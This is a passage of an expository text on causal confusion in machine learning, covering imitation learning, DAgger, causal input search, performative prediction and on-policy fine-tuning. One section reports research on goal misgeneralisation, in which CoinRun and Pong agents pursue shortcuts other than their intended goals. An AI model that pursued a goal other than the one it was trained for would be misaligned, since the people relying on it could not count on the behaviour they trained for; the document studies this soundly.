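
p_off(c | h) ∝ p(c) ∏ᵢ π_E(aᵢ | c) P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

If the learner produced the history, each pull depended only on what had happened before it. The chance of the pull is then the same whichever arm is correct, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1:

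p_on(c | h) ∝ p(c) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

An off-policy learner, trained only on the expert's play, uses the first formula even for its own pulls. Suppose there are five arms, the expert errs 5 percent of the time, and the signal is wrong 40 percent of the time. The learner pulls one arm at random and gets a negative signal.

| | If the pulled arm is correct | If a particular other arm is correct |
|---|---|---|
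| Chance that the expert would make this pull | 0.95 | 0.0125 |
| Chance of a negative signal | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Off-policy probability | 93 percent | 2 percent |
| On-policy probability | 14 percent | 21 percent |

The signal was evidence against the arm, so the on-policy learner lowers the probability that the arm is correct from 20 to 14 percent. The off-policy learner raises it to 93 percent, because it treats the pull as an expert's and an expert would rarely pull a wrong arm. If each learner then imitates the expert, the off-policy learner has an 88 percent chance of pulling the same arm again, compared with 15 percent for the on-policy learner.

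More experience doesn't correct the off-policy learner. Each repeated pull multiplies the odds of that arm, relative to any other, by 0.95/0.0125 = 76, while a negative signal divides them by only 1.5. If the signal were wrong 1 percent of the time, a negative signal would divide the odds by 99, more than offsetting the pull. The pull and the signal both change the odds at every step, so the odds tend either to keep growing or to keep shrinking, and a small change in the signal's error rate can determine which.

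Swamy and colleagues found such phase transitions in simulations with five arms and 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials. In some settings the off-policy learner eventually did as well as the expert. In others it repeated its first arm indefinitely and was right only a fifth of the time. A slight change in either error rate could switch it between these outcomes. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting except ε_obs = 0.5, where the signal carries no information. Both learners calculated their probabilities by Bayesian inference, so the off-policy failures don't come from having too few demonstrations or too small a network.

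Off-policy learning worked in more settings when the expert was less reliable, because each pull by an expert who often errs reveals less about the correct arm. With an error rate of 50 percent, a repeated pull multiplies the odds that the arm is correct by only 4.

### The same loss on different data

Neural networks usually learn such probabilities from examples instead of applying Bayes' rule. In the expert's recordings, the expert pulls the same arm again after a negative signal 88 percent of the time. A network trained on those recordings with the usual cross-entropy loss learns this probability and latches. If the learner instead pulls the first arm at random and the expert then reveals which arm they would pull, the expert's answer matches the learner's arm 15 percent of the time. The same network, trained on these answers with the same loss, learns a probability of 15 percent.

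Ortega and colleagues call the second procedure counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, its action stays in the history, and the loss penalises it for giving low probability to the action the expert would have taken. With a flexible enough network, the learner's predictions converge to the distribution in which past actions count as interventions.

Recordings alone can't replace the expert here. If the learner picks a different arm from the expert in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer shows what would have happened. Switching to a recording that starts with the learner's arm doesn't help, because a different arm may have been correct in that episode. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is true even if the dataset contains every possible sequence, and they consider learning such a policy from recordings an open problem. The problem is mild where the observations already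 reveal the hidden cause. If the model could see into the boxes through a window, it wouldn't matter whether it treated its choice as its own or the expert's.

Language models learn from text that people wrote and then continue text that they have partly written themselves, so they could make the same mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the context. Prompting them to check their work didn't fully fix this. Showing them only the most recent turns let them keep going for longer, but that works only when older turns don't matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises evidence that the effect doesn't depend on scale and disappears when models reason before they answer. Models that can reason this way have usually had reinforcement learning on their own outputs. That would fit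 the argument here, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the reasoning.

A policy can use its past actions too little as well as too much, so poor results with a longer history don't always mean latching. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that robot policies often get much worse when they receive more history, and that some of the extra inputs are spurious. Yet its remedy trains the policy to predict past actions along with future ones, to restore a dependence between them that ordinary training loses.

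### Letting the learner drive while the expert labels

The best-known method of this kind predates the work on self-delusion. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
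2. The current policy performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking over at random steps, and the system records the situations that arise.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
4. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

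Ross and colleagues compare the worst cases of this method and plain imitation. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters. Its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations in which it errs at every remaining step. For DAgger, the excess is at most

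u T ε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in the situations that arose during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the first bound is 1,000, which allows the policy to fail at every step. If u is 3 and ε_N is also one in 1,000, the second is 3 plus the constant. The guarantee assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It's no better than the first bound if a single mistake can ruin the whole task, because u is then as large as T.

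In a racing game where the kart could fall off the track, training the cloned policy on more of the human expert's laps didn't help, because the laps were all similar. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and the recordings contained no examples of getting free. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck, but the expert labeled those moments with the action to take, and the policies learned to escape.

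Being stuck is an unfamiliar situation, so these results don't establish that DAgger removed a causal confusion. The Mario policy's inputs included its last six actions, which could have caused latching, but Ross and colleagues didn't test for it. Ortega and colleagues distinguish the two problems. If unfamiliar situations are the only difficulty, DAgger's advantage shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert. But if the expert acts on hidden information, the student needs labels for the situations its own actions lead to, no matter how expressive it is or how many recordings it has.

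Swamy and colleagues tested the hidden-information case with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed that the expert knew. In one task the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and in the other it learned the target after 200 steps. They trained policies by cloning and by DAgger, each with and without the last five steps of history. Cloned policies earned less reward with the history, although it contained useful evidence about the target. DAgger policies showed no such sharp decline, and given enough time, they predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. DAgger received many more labelled runs, so the two methods' overall scores can't be compared fairly, but the opposite effects of adding history are good evidence for the theory. Each result comes from only four training runs.

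DAgger uses an ordinary supervised loss, and every round is an ERM fit to the data so far. Kirk was pessimistic about fine-tuning because it relied on an ERM-like objective, but that objective works here because the learner produces the situations and the expert produces the labels. Changing either source can spoil the result. If the expert also produces the situations, the method is behavioural cloning. If the learner's own actions serve as labels, it trains to repeat its mistakes. *Joint On-and-Off Policy Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives an example from robots that follow written directions. An earlier system let the policy act and called in the expert only when the robot strayed too far, so some of the policy's wrong actions remained among the labels. The newer method relabels every situation the robot visited with the expert's action.

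A car maker could log its model's driving, have expert drivers label the situations afterwards and retrain in the usual way. The data would be on-policy, even though the software would never have to update itself on the road.

### Searching for the right inputs

DAgger can need many labels. De Haan and colleagues tried to reduce that number by searching directly for the inputs a policy should use. They first tested whether the recordings alone were enough to identify those inputs. In the task of driving a car up a hill, they measured how much each input reveals about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. Only a true cause should add information. All three inputs added almost nothing, and the spurious one added the most, at 0.027 bits compared with 0.013 and 0.019 for the others. The previous state and action nearly determine the current state, so even a true cause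 adds little.

They therefore trained one network to act under every possible assumption about which inputs matter. During training, they switched off some inputs with a random mask and also gave the network the mask. Afterwards, choosing a mask selected the policy that used only the inputs that mask left on. They then tried two methods of finding the right mask by intervention.

In policy execution, the system picks a mask, acts with it for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and later episodes favour masks with higher predicted rewards. With 30 inputs there are about a billion masks, but the regression estimates only about 30 numbers. In the expert-query method, the system acts with a mixture of masks to collect situations, picks those where the actions differ most between masks, and asks the expert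 what to do in them. It then favours the masks whose actions best match the expert's answers.

Policy execution recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes on the hill task and the hopping robot. The researchers confirmed that the chosen masks kept the true causes and left out the previous action. This is stronger evidence than the recovered reward that causal confusion was removed, because it shows directly that the policy no longer receives the spurious input.

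On the hopping robot, they compared this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network is trained to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable. GAIL reached similar performance but needed about 1,500 episodes. Its learning curves were much the same with and without the previous action in the input, so causal confusion didn't seem to affect it. GAIL receives no labels for the learner's situations and has no step for identifying causes, which suggests that practice in the environment can be enough to avoid causal confusion, though it is slow.

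Expert queries also worked on both tasks, and few were needed, but the final policies earned less reward than those from policy execution. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on the hill task and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to earn similar rewards. De Haan and colleagues report only rewards for DAgger, so its policies may still have relied partly on the previous action.

In the Atari games, the researchers compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers and used those as the inputs. Policy execution improved the score in all three games, and in two of them it matched a policy whose images didn't show the previous action. Expert queries didn't help in these games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor proxy for reward. A policy can agree with the expert in nearly every frame of Pong and still lose if it makes mistakes in the few that decide a point.

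The search relies on each input carrying either a cause or a spurious feature, but not both. When the researchers mixed the hill task's inputs with a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The network's weights also stay fixed during the search, so the search can only choose among policies the network has already learned. It can't help if none of them uses the right features.

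### When acting is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy imitation can match the expert's average performance over a long enough episode if the policy can represent the right behaviour and two other conditions hold.

One condition is identifiability, meaning that the model must eventually be able to infer from the history what the expert knew. The bandit's correct arm stays the same throughout an episode, so even a noisy signal identifies it in time, unless the signal is wrong exactly half the time. History also helps little if the hidden factor changes at every step and leaves a trace only once, because each observation then gives no information about the next decision.

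The other is recoverability. Swamy and colleagues define a constant H, which limits how much reward a learner can lose from any one mistake if the expert takes over afterwards, much like u in DAgger's bound. In the long run, the average gap between an on-policy learner and the expert is at most H times the error that remains late in the episode, because early mistakes drop out of the average. The bound for an off-policy learner adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones.

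In their example of the off-policy problem, a learner walks beside a cliff and falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The chance of an error shrinks towards zero, but the sum of these chances grows without limit, so the learner is practically certain to fall eventually and earns nothing after that. The on-policy guarantee isn't much use at a cliff either, because H grows with the length of the episode.

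On-policy methods also need someone or something to respond to the learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods for hidden context require a demonstrator who can answer during training, a simulator, or both. The learner's actions must also affect the relevant feature, so the car that brakes for painted crossings may never correct this mistake through its own driving.

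A subtler difficulty arises when the learner's own choices track the hidden cause. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate it with a casino that has studied how its customers choose between two slot machines, M1 and M2. The choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and the gamblers don't realise this. The casino sets the chance of winning accordingly:

| Gambler and lights | Preferred machine | Chance of winning on it | Chance on the other machine |
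|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | M2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk, not blinking | M2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their preference win 15 percent of the time on either machine. A state inspector who assigns people to machines at random finds that both pay out 30 percent of the time, the legal minimum. Standard bandit algorithms learn these randomised averages, which are equal, so they do no better than choosing at random. Yet a gambler who always played the machine they didn't prefer would win 45 percent of the time.

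Randomisation lets the inspector estimate each machine's average effect correctly, but it discards the gambler's preference, the only available sign of the hidden state. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore have the learner note which machine it is inclined to play before it decides, and compare the results of following that preference with those of going against it. They measured regret, the winnings a player loses by not making the best choice each time. Over 1,000 rounds, a standard algorithm (Thompson sampling) had an average regret of 150. Adding the preference as an input reduced this to 11. A version that also used records of ordinary gamblers, to estimate in advance what following the preference would pay, reduced it to 0.9.

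In a second casino, gamblers who prefer M1 and play it win 40 percent of the time, while those who prefer M2 and play it win 15 percent. When machines are assigned at random, M2 looks slightly better, with a win rate of 37.5 percent against 35 percent for M1. The best rule is again to play the machine the gambler doesn't prefer, but a model can't learn this from the gamblers' own choices alone or from random assignment alone.

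A trained model is in the gambler's position if its choices respond to something missing from its training records. For example, a driving network might react to glare in the camera image when the log keeps only speed, position and the action taken. Storing the full input would solve this. When a person makes the decision, nobody can store everything that influenced it, but the system can ask what the person intends to do and sometimes assign a different action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this counterfactual randomisation and extends it from single choices to sequences of decisions. Since asking a person at every step would take a lot of effort, it also develops a method for learning a policy when the agent can use human input only a limited number of times.

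## Agents that keep a shortcut after online training

Many agents trained only by reinforcement learning still rely on shortcuts, even though this training should be a good way to avoid causal confusion. The agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so its data come from its own actions, and no expert's hidden knowledge influences those actions. But acting can break a correlation only if the agent's actions affect it, and the agent learns from the break only if its reward changes as a result. A correlation can therefore survive any amount of practice if the environment fixes it, or if the agent could break it but has no reason to.

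### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

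More practice on the same levels could not have corrected this. The coin was always at the end of the level and the agent could not move it, so going to the end earned the same reward as going to the coin, however the agent explored.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Randomising just 2 percent of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the results, and randomising more helped further. At 2 percent, an agent that always ran to the right would have lost at most 2 percent of its reward. That small loss was probably enough because going for the coin gives up no reward in the other levels. But the researchers had to supply the exceptions, and an agent deployed where the coin is always at the end will not come across any.

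Even without randomised levels, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent, though the difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper reports that another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards, learned the correct goal. An agent can learn from levels without rewards that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them the reward depends on, so the algorithm must have determined that some other way.

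How much variation an agent needs to drop a shortcut depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. Their experience contradicted the shortcut, since going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. But the corner was still near the cheese, so the agents lost little by going there.

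An agent can learn a real causal effect and still be misled by it. In another of the games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key could earn another reward. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. They had learned roughly the right value of P(reward | do(collect a key)) for the training levels. That value depended on the surplus of chests, but every training level had this surplus, so experimenting with keys there would not have revealed the dependence.

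Each agent has a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and critic had learned different shortcuts. This matters for further training because a policy can go wrong even if its critic has learned the true value of each position.

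### Pong and the opponent's paddle

CoinRun's standard levels contain a shortcut because the coin is always at the end. Pong, an Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, has one too. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) gave an early sign that agents exploit this. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often reached the full 21 points. They did no better than random play when they faced a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time.

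Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found more direct evidence with agents whose decisions can be read as a decision tree. One such agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's height and the ball's height were correlated above 0.99, and the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both these agents and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a developer who relied on those maps would have missed the problem.

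An agent given no information about the opponent learned to play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. The ball's position was therefore enough to play the game, but training with reward had not made the first agent use it. The fix depended on a person noticing the shortcut and removing the information about the opponent from the inputs.

The agent's own play sometimes breaks the link between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes an agent that perfects a "kill shot" that the opponent cannot reach in time, which leaves the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights. But the ball is then moving away from the agent, so nothing the agent does with its own paddle can affect the point or the reward. The same paper reports that changing the opponent's behaviour during training did lead to more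 general skills.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem was specific to a few agents. They built a collection of modified Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. In their version of Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball approaches the agent. The table gives typical scores for six learning algorithms, on a scale from −21 (worst) to 21 (best).

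| Algorithm | Original Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Only IMPALA still won, though it had been much weaker than most of the other agents in the original game. Its network also differs from the others', so the comparison doesn't show what protected it.

More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a simplified version of it. Their scores rose in 13 of the games. The agents' scores usually fell, and even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 games. Some agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did, so seeing the objects correctly is not enough to avoid shortcuts.

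Not every drop is evidence of causal confusion. In *Kangaroo*, the player should climb up to rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, as Delfosse and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper. When they removed the dangers, including the monkeys, for the 2025 tests, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent had correctly learned what earned points in the original game, and the modification removed it. In *Boxing*, changing the player's colour to red cut PPO's score from 99 to −1, which may be because the image was unfamiliar, as with the robot arms. The *Pong* result is more convincing because only the opponent's movement changed, and everything on the screen looked the same.

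Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt a set of Atari games from scratch. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games also did worse under most modifications, including simplifications. The researchers warn that some modifications also change the objective or the best strategy, which makes those comparisons ambiguous. The rebuilt games make training on many variants much faster, since an agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

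### After a second round of rewards

The Atari tests measured agents immediately after a change, without further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's goals when training continues with a different reward. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 96 then trained for another 3 million steps on a second goal. Afterwards, the researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing each pair in mazes and recording which object the agent reached first.

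The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90 percent of the object pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Features from the first goal kept their value after the second round, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

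Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent's values are a few numbers that training adjusts. Each round of training can be understood as a projection, the smallest change to those numbers that makes the new goal attractive enough. To see how this produces their findings in a simplified example, suppose an object's value is the sum of its features' values, all features are equally easy to learn, and training stops when the goal is worth 1.

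| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the first round, a red diamond is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The second round adds the remaining 0.5, split between red and diamond. The cross keeps its value because no cross appears in the second round. If the shortcut is "go to red things" and the intended goal is diamonds, the second round strengthens the shortcut.

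These are toy mazes, and real features are not equally easy to learn (Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour). The mazes behind these findings also contained only the current goal, so an agent was not penalised for still being attracted to the old one. But the same would be true of a deployed agent whose new environment does not contain what it wrongly values. As in Lubana's photographs that no longer contained the boxes, nothing in the new data penalises the old habit, although here the agent produces the data itself.

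### Exploration as a remedy

Exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, can expose false links that the agent is able to break but has had no reason to. Suppose the shopkeeper in the cloudy town lets the retrained model decide what customers wear. It still forecasts a 0.68 chance of an ice cream sale with shorts and 0.28 without, so it picks shorts every day. Customers then buy ice cream on 38 percent of days, and as these records accumulate, the forecast with shorts falls to 0.38. The forecast without shorts stays at 0.28 because the model never tries other clothes. It still attributes a gain of 10 percentage points to shorts, when the true effect is zero, so it keeps picking them.

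A hundred randomly chosen days without shorts would show a rate near 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.05, which would usually correct the mistake. The model could run this experiment, but it has no reason to if its only objective is the best outcome each day.

Clare Lyle proposed exploration as a remedy in a 2021 workshop paper, *Resolving causal confusion in reinforcement learning via robust exploration*. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) applies a related idea to recorded data. The learner selects which examples to train on, which reduces causal confusion in fewer training steps than random sampling. Selecting examples can make better use of recorded exceptions to a correlation, but it can't add new ones. The paper leaves open how well the method works on larger and noisier problems, or when an agent moves from recorded data to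 live training.

A different approach is to pay the agent for variety. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a bonus to the reward based on what it calls causal entropy:

H(a | do(s)) = E[−log π(a | do(s))]

Here π(a | do(s)) is the probability that the policy takes action a after an intervention on the state. The bonus is larger when the agent's actions are harder to predict, which is meant to encourage exploration and make the policy less sensitive to confounders.

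Varied actions alone won't necessarily separate a cause from a shortcut, though. The CoinRun agents already received a small, ordinary bonus for unpredictable actions, without the intervention, and they still learned to ignore the coin because no sequence of moves could have put it somewhere else. Random actions are also inefficient when the informative experiment takes many moves. If an agent has four moves to choose from and needs ten particular moves in a row to expose a false link, random play will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts.

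### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem that may seem to support a stronger conclusion. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping it. A mixture applies several such interventions with chosen probabilities.

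Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all tasks of this type, one can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities, for all the variables that influence utility, from the best policies under every mixture of local interventions. If the agent's expected utility falls slightly short of the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

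The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a stallholder in the cloudy town can stock either soup, for a guaranteed profit of 0.5, or ice cream, for a profit of 1 if the customer wants it and 0 otherwise. The stallholder can't see the weather. Someone else chooses the customer's clothes and, with a known probability r, also makes the customer want ice cream. The expected profit from ice cream is then 0.38(1 − r) + r, which exceeds 0.5 once r is above 0.19. An ideal agent switches from soup to ice cream at that point, whether or not the customer has been put in shorts. An observer who sees this can work out that the customer would otherwise want ice cream with probability 0.38, and that shorts have no effect. A confused agent, which uses 0.68 for a customer in shorts and 0.28 for one without, would always stock ice cream in the first case but wait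 until r reached 0.31 in the second.

The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust and does not specify what training would produce one. Richens and Everitt say that rewarding an agent need not teach it a causal model, and can't if the training data don't contain enough information to identify the model. CoinRun's original levels are an example, because they are equally consistent with a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. A single deployment environment also presents only a small part of the shifts the theorem requires, which include interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but less.

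The agent in the theorem must also handle each shift without retraining, although it may be told what has changed. Continual training can keep errors low without meeting that standard. If a car maker collects new recordings and retrains its software for every new dashboard, the software may work on each dashboard in turn without having learned a causal model.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the agents in this section, because it excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

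There is also evidence that an agent can do well in one environment with a poor model of it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that learn an explicit model of the game and use it for practice. The agents played well, but their models were weak, and the same gap was widespread across 26 Atari games. These results don't measure everything the agents know, since their policies may contain knowledge that their models lack.

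### Language models as experimenters

In the greenhouse experiments of Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, language models often tested the wrong control, although a model that can use tools might explore more deliberately than a game-playing agent. Tests adapted from child psychology point to a more specific weakness. In these tests, a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the participant tries different objects to find out which are blickets. One blicket is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires two or more together.

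*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews results showing that agents trained by reinforcement learning or behavioural cloning learned the causal structures they met in training but failed on new ones. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents reliably identified disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Human adults have a similar bias, while young children explore with fewer preconceptions.

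This kind of bias can stop exploration from correcting a mistake. Suppose a machine needs objects A and B together to light up. A learner that assumes one object is enough will test each separately, see no light, and conclude that neither matters. With ten objects there are 45 pairs, and a learner won't test them all unless it has some reason to think that pairs might matter.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

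Developers of language models face a similar choice between retraining and online training. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because the examples come from outside the current model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that this is true even if an earlier version of the model wrote the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model usually trains on answers it has just produced.

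Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards On-Policy SFT* that supervised fine-tuning often generalises less well than reinforcement learning, and they attribute the gap mainly to on-policy data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation with a comparison that changed the source of the data but kept the supervised objective. The model was trained to reason more briefly. When the training examples came continually from the current model, its answers quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. When they came from a fixed dataset, the answers shortened only modestly and performance fell substantially. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) found that even an approximation of on-policy learning that needs little compute, and treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, improved generalisation in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

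These results fit the evidence from imitation learning that a learner benefits from training on situations its own actions create, but they are weaker evidence about spurious features. "Generalisation" has different meanings in this literature. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), for example, out-of-distribution performance means performance on general abilities that the model acquired in its original training and that fine-tuning didn't target. A model can score well on that measure because it forgot less, even if it doesn't rely on better reasons for its answers. A counterfactual test could help distinguish less forgetting from better reasons.

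On-policy training can't be expected to remove every shortcut of this kind either. In one of Shuieh and colleagues' training sets, the correct answers to arithmetic problems were nearly always between 1 and 5. If a developer applied reinforcement learning to the same problems, the model would produce its own answers, but a model that had learned to favour small numbers would rarely lose reward for it, because the developer would still have chosen problems with mostly small answers.

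## When the deployed model shapes its own training data

A model can change its future training data without taking any action, because people act on its predictions. For example, a bank charges more interest to applicants with high risk scores, which makes them more likely to default. Drivers avoid a road that an app shows as congested, and the congestion clears. The records collected afterwards partly reflect the model's earlier predictions, so retraining on them can teach the model a correlation that its deployment created.

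### A risk score that doctors act on

Suppose patients with a certain symptom have a 30 percent risk of dying without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat a patient when the hospital's model predicts a risk above 20 percent. The hospital trains the first model on records of untreated patients, then retrains it after each round using only that round's records.

| Round | Predicted risk | What doctors do | Deaths |
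|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | Treat | 15 percent |
| 2 | 15 percent | Don't treat | 30 percent |
| 3 | 30 percent | Treat | 15 percent |
| 4 | 15 percent | Don't treat | 30 percent |

Every model in the table fits its training records perfectly and would pass a check on held-out records from the same round, but its predictions for the next patients are off by 15 percentage points. Deaths average 22.5 percent. They would have stayed at 15 percent if doctors had always treated the symptom.

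Retraining also creates a new spurious correlation. Suppose patients without the symptom have an 18 percent risk of death and never receive the treatment. In the original records, patients with the symptom died more often than those without it (30 against 18 percent), but in the records from round 1 they died less often (15 against 18 percent). A model retrained on the round 1 records learns that the symptom predicts a lower risk of death. This is correct as a description of those records, but the doctors need P(death | symptom, do(no treatment)), which is still 30 percent.

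*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a similar case with real data, in which a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for people with asthma. Their risk was lower because they had already received more aggressive care, so a hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the prediction would have taken away what made their risk low.

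Keeping all the old records helps only a little. If the hospital pools equal numbers of patients from every round, the predictions after round 1 stay between 20 and 22.5 percent. Doctors then treat the symptom in two rounds out of three, and in the long run 20 percent of patients die.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary supervised learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model, so they write D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on a model with parameters θ. Each retraining minimises the average loss on the data that the previous model brought about:

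θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

where Z is an example and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if this update returns the same model, so that more retraining changes nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. For the loss, γ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its gradient can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. If the loss lacks either property, or ε is too large, retraining may never converge.

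The doctors' threshold violates the condition. A tiny change that moves predicted risk across 20 percent switches the treatment of every patient with the symptom, and no finite ε allows such a jump. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example with the same problem, in which successive models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

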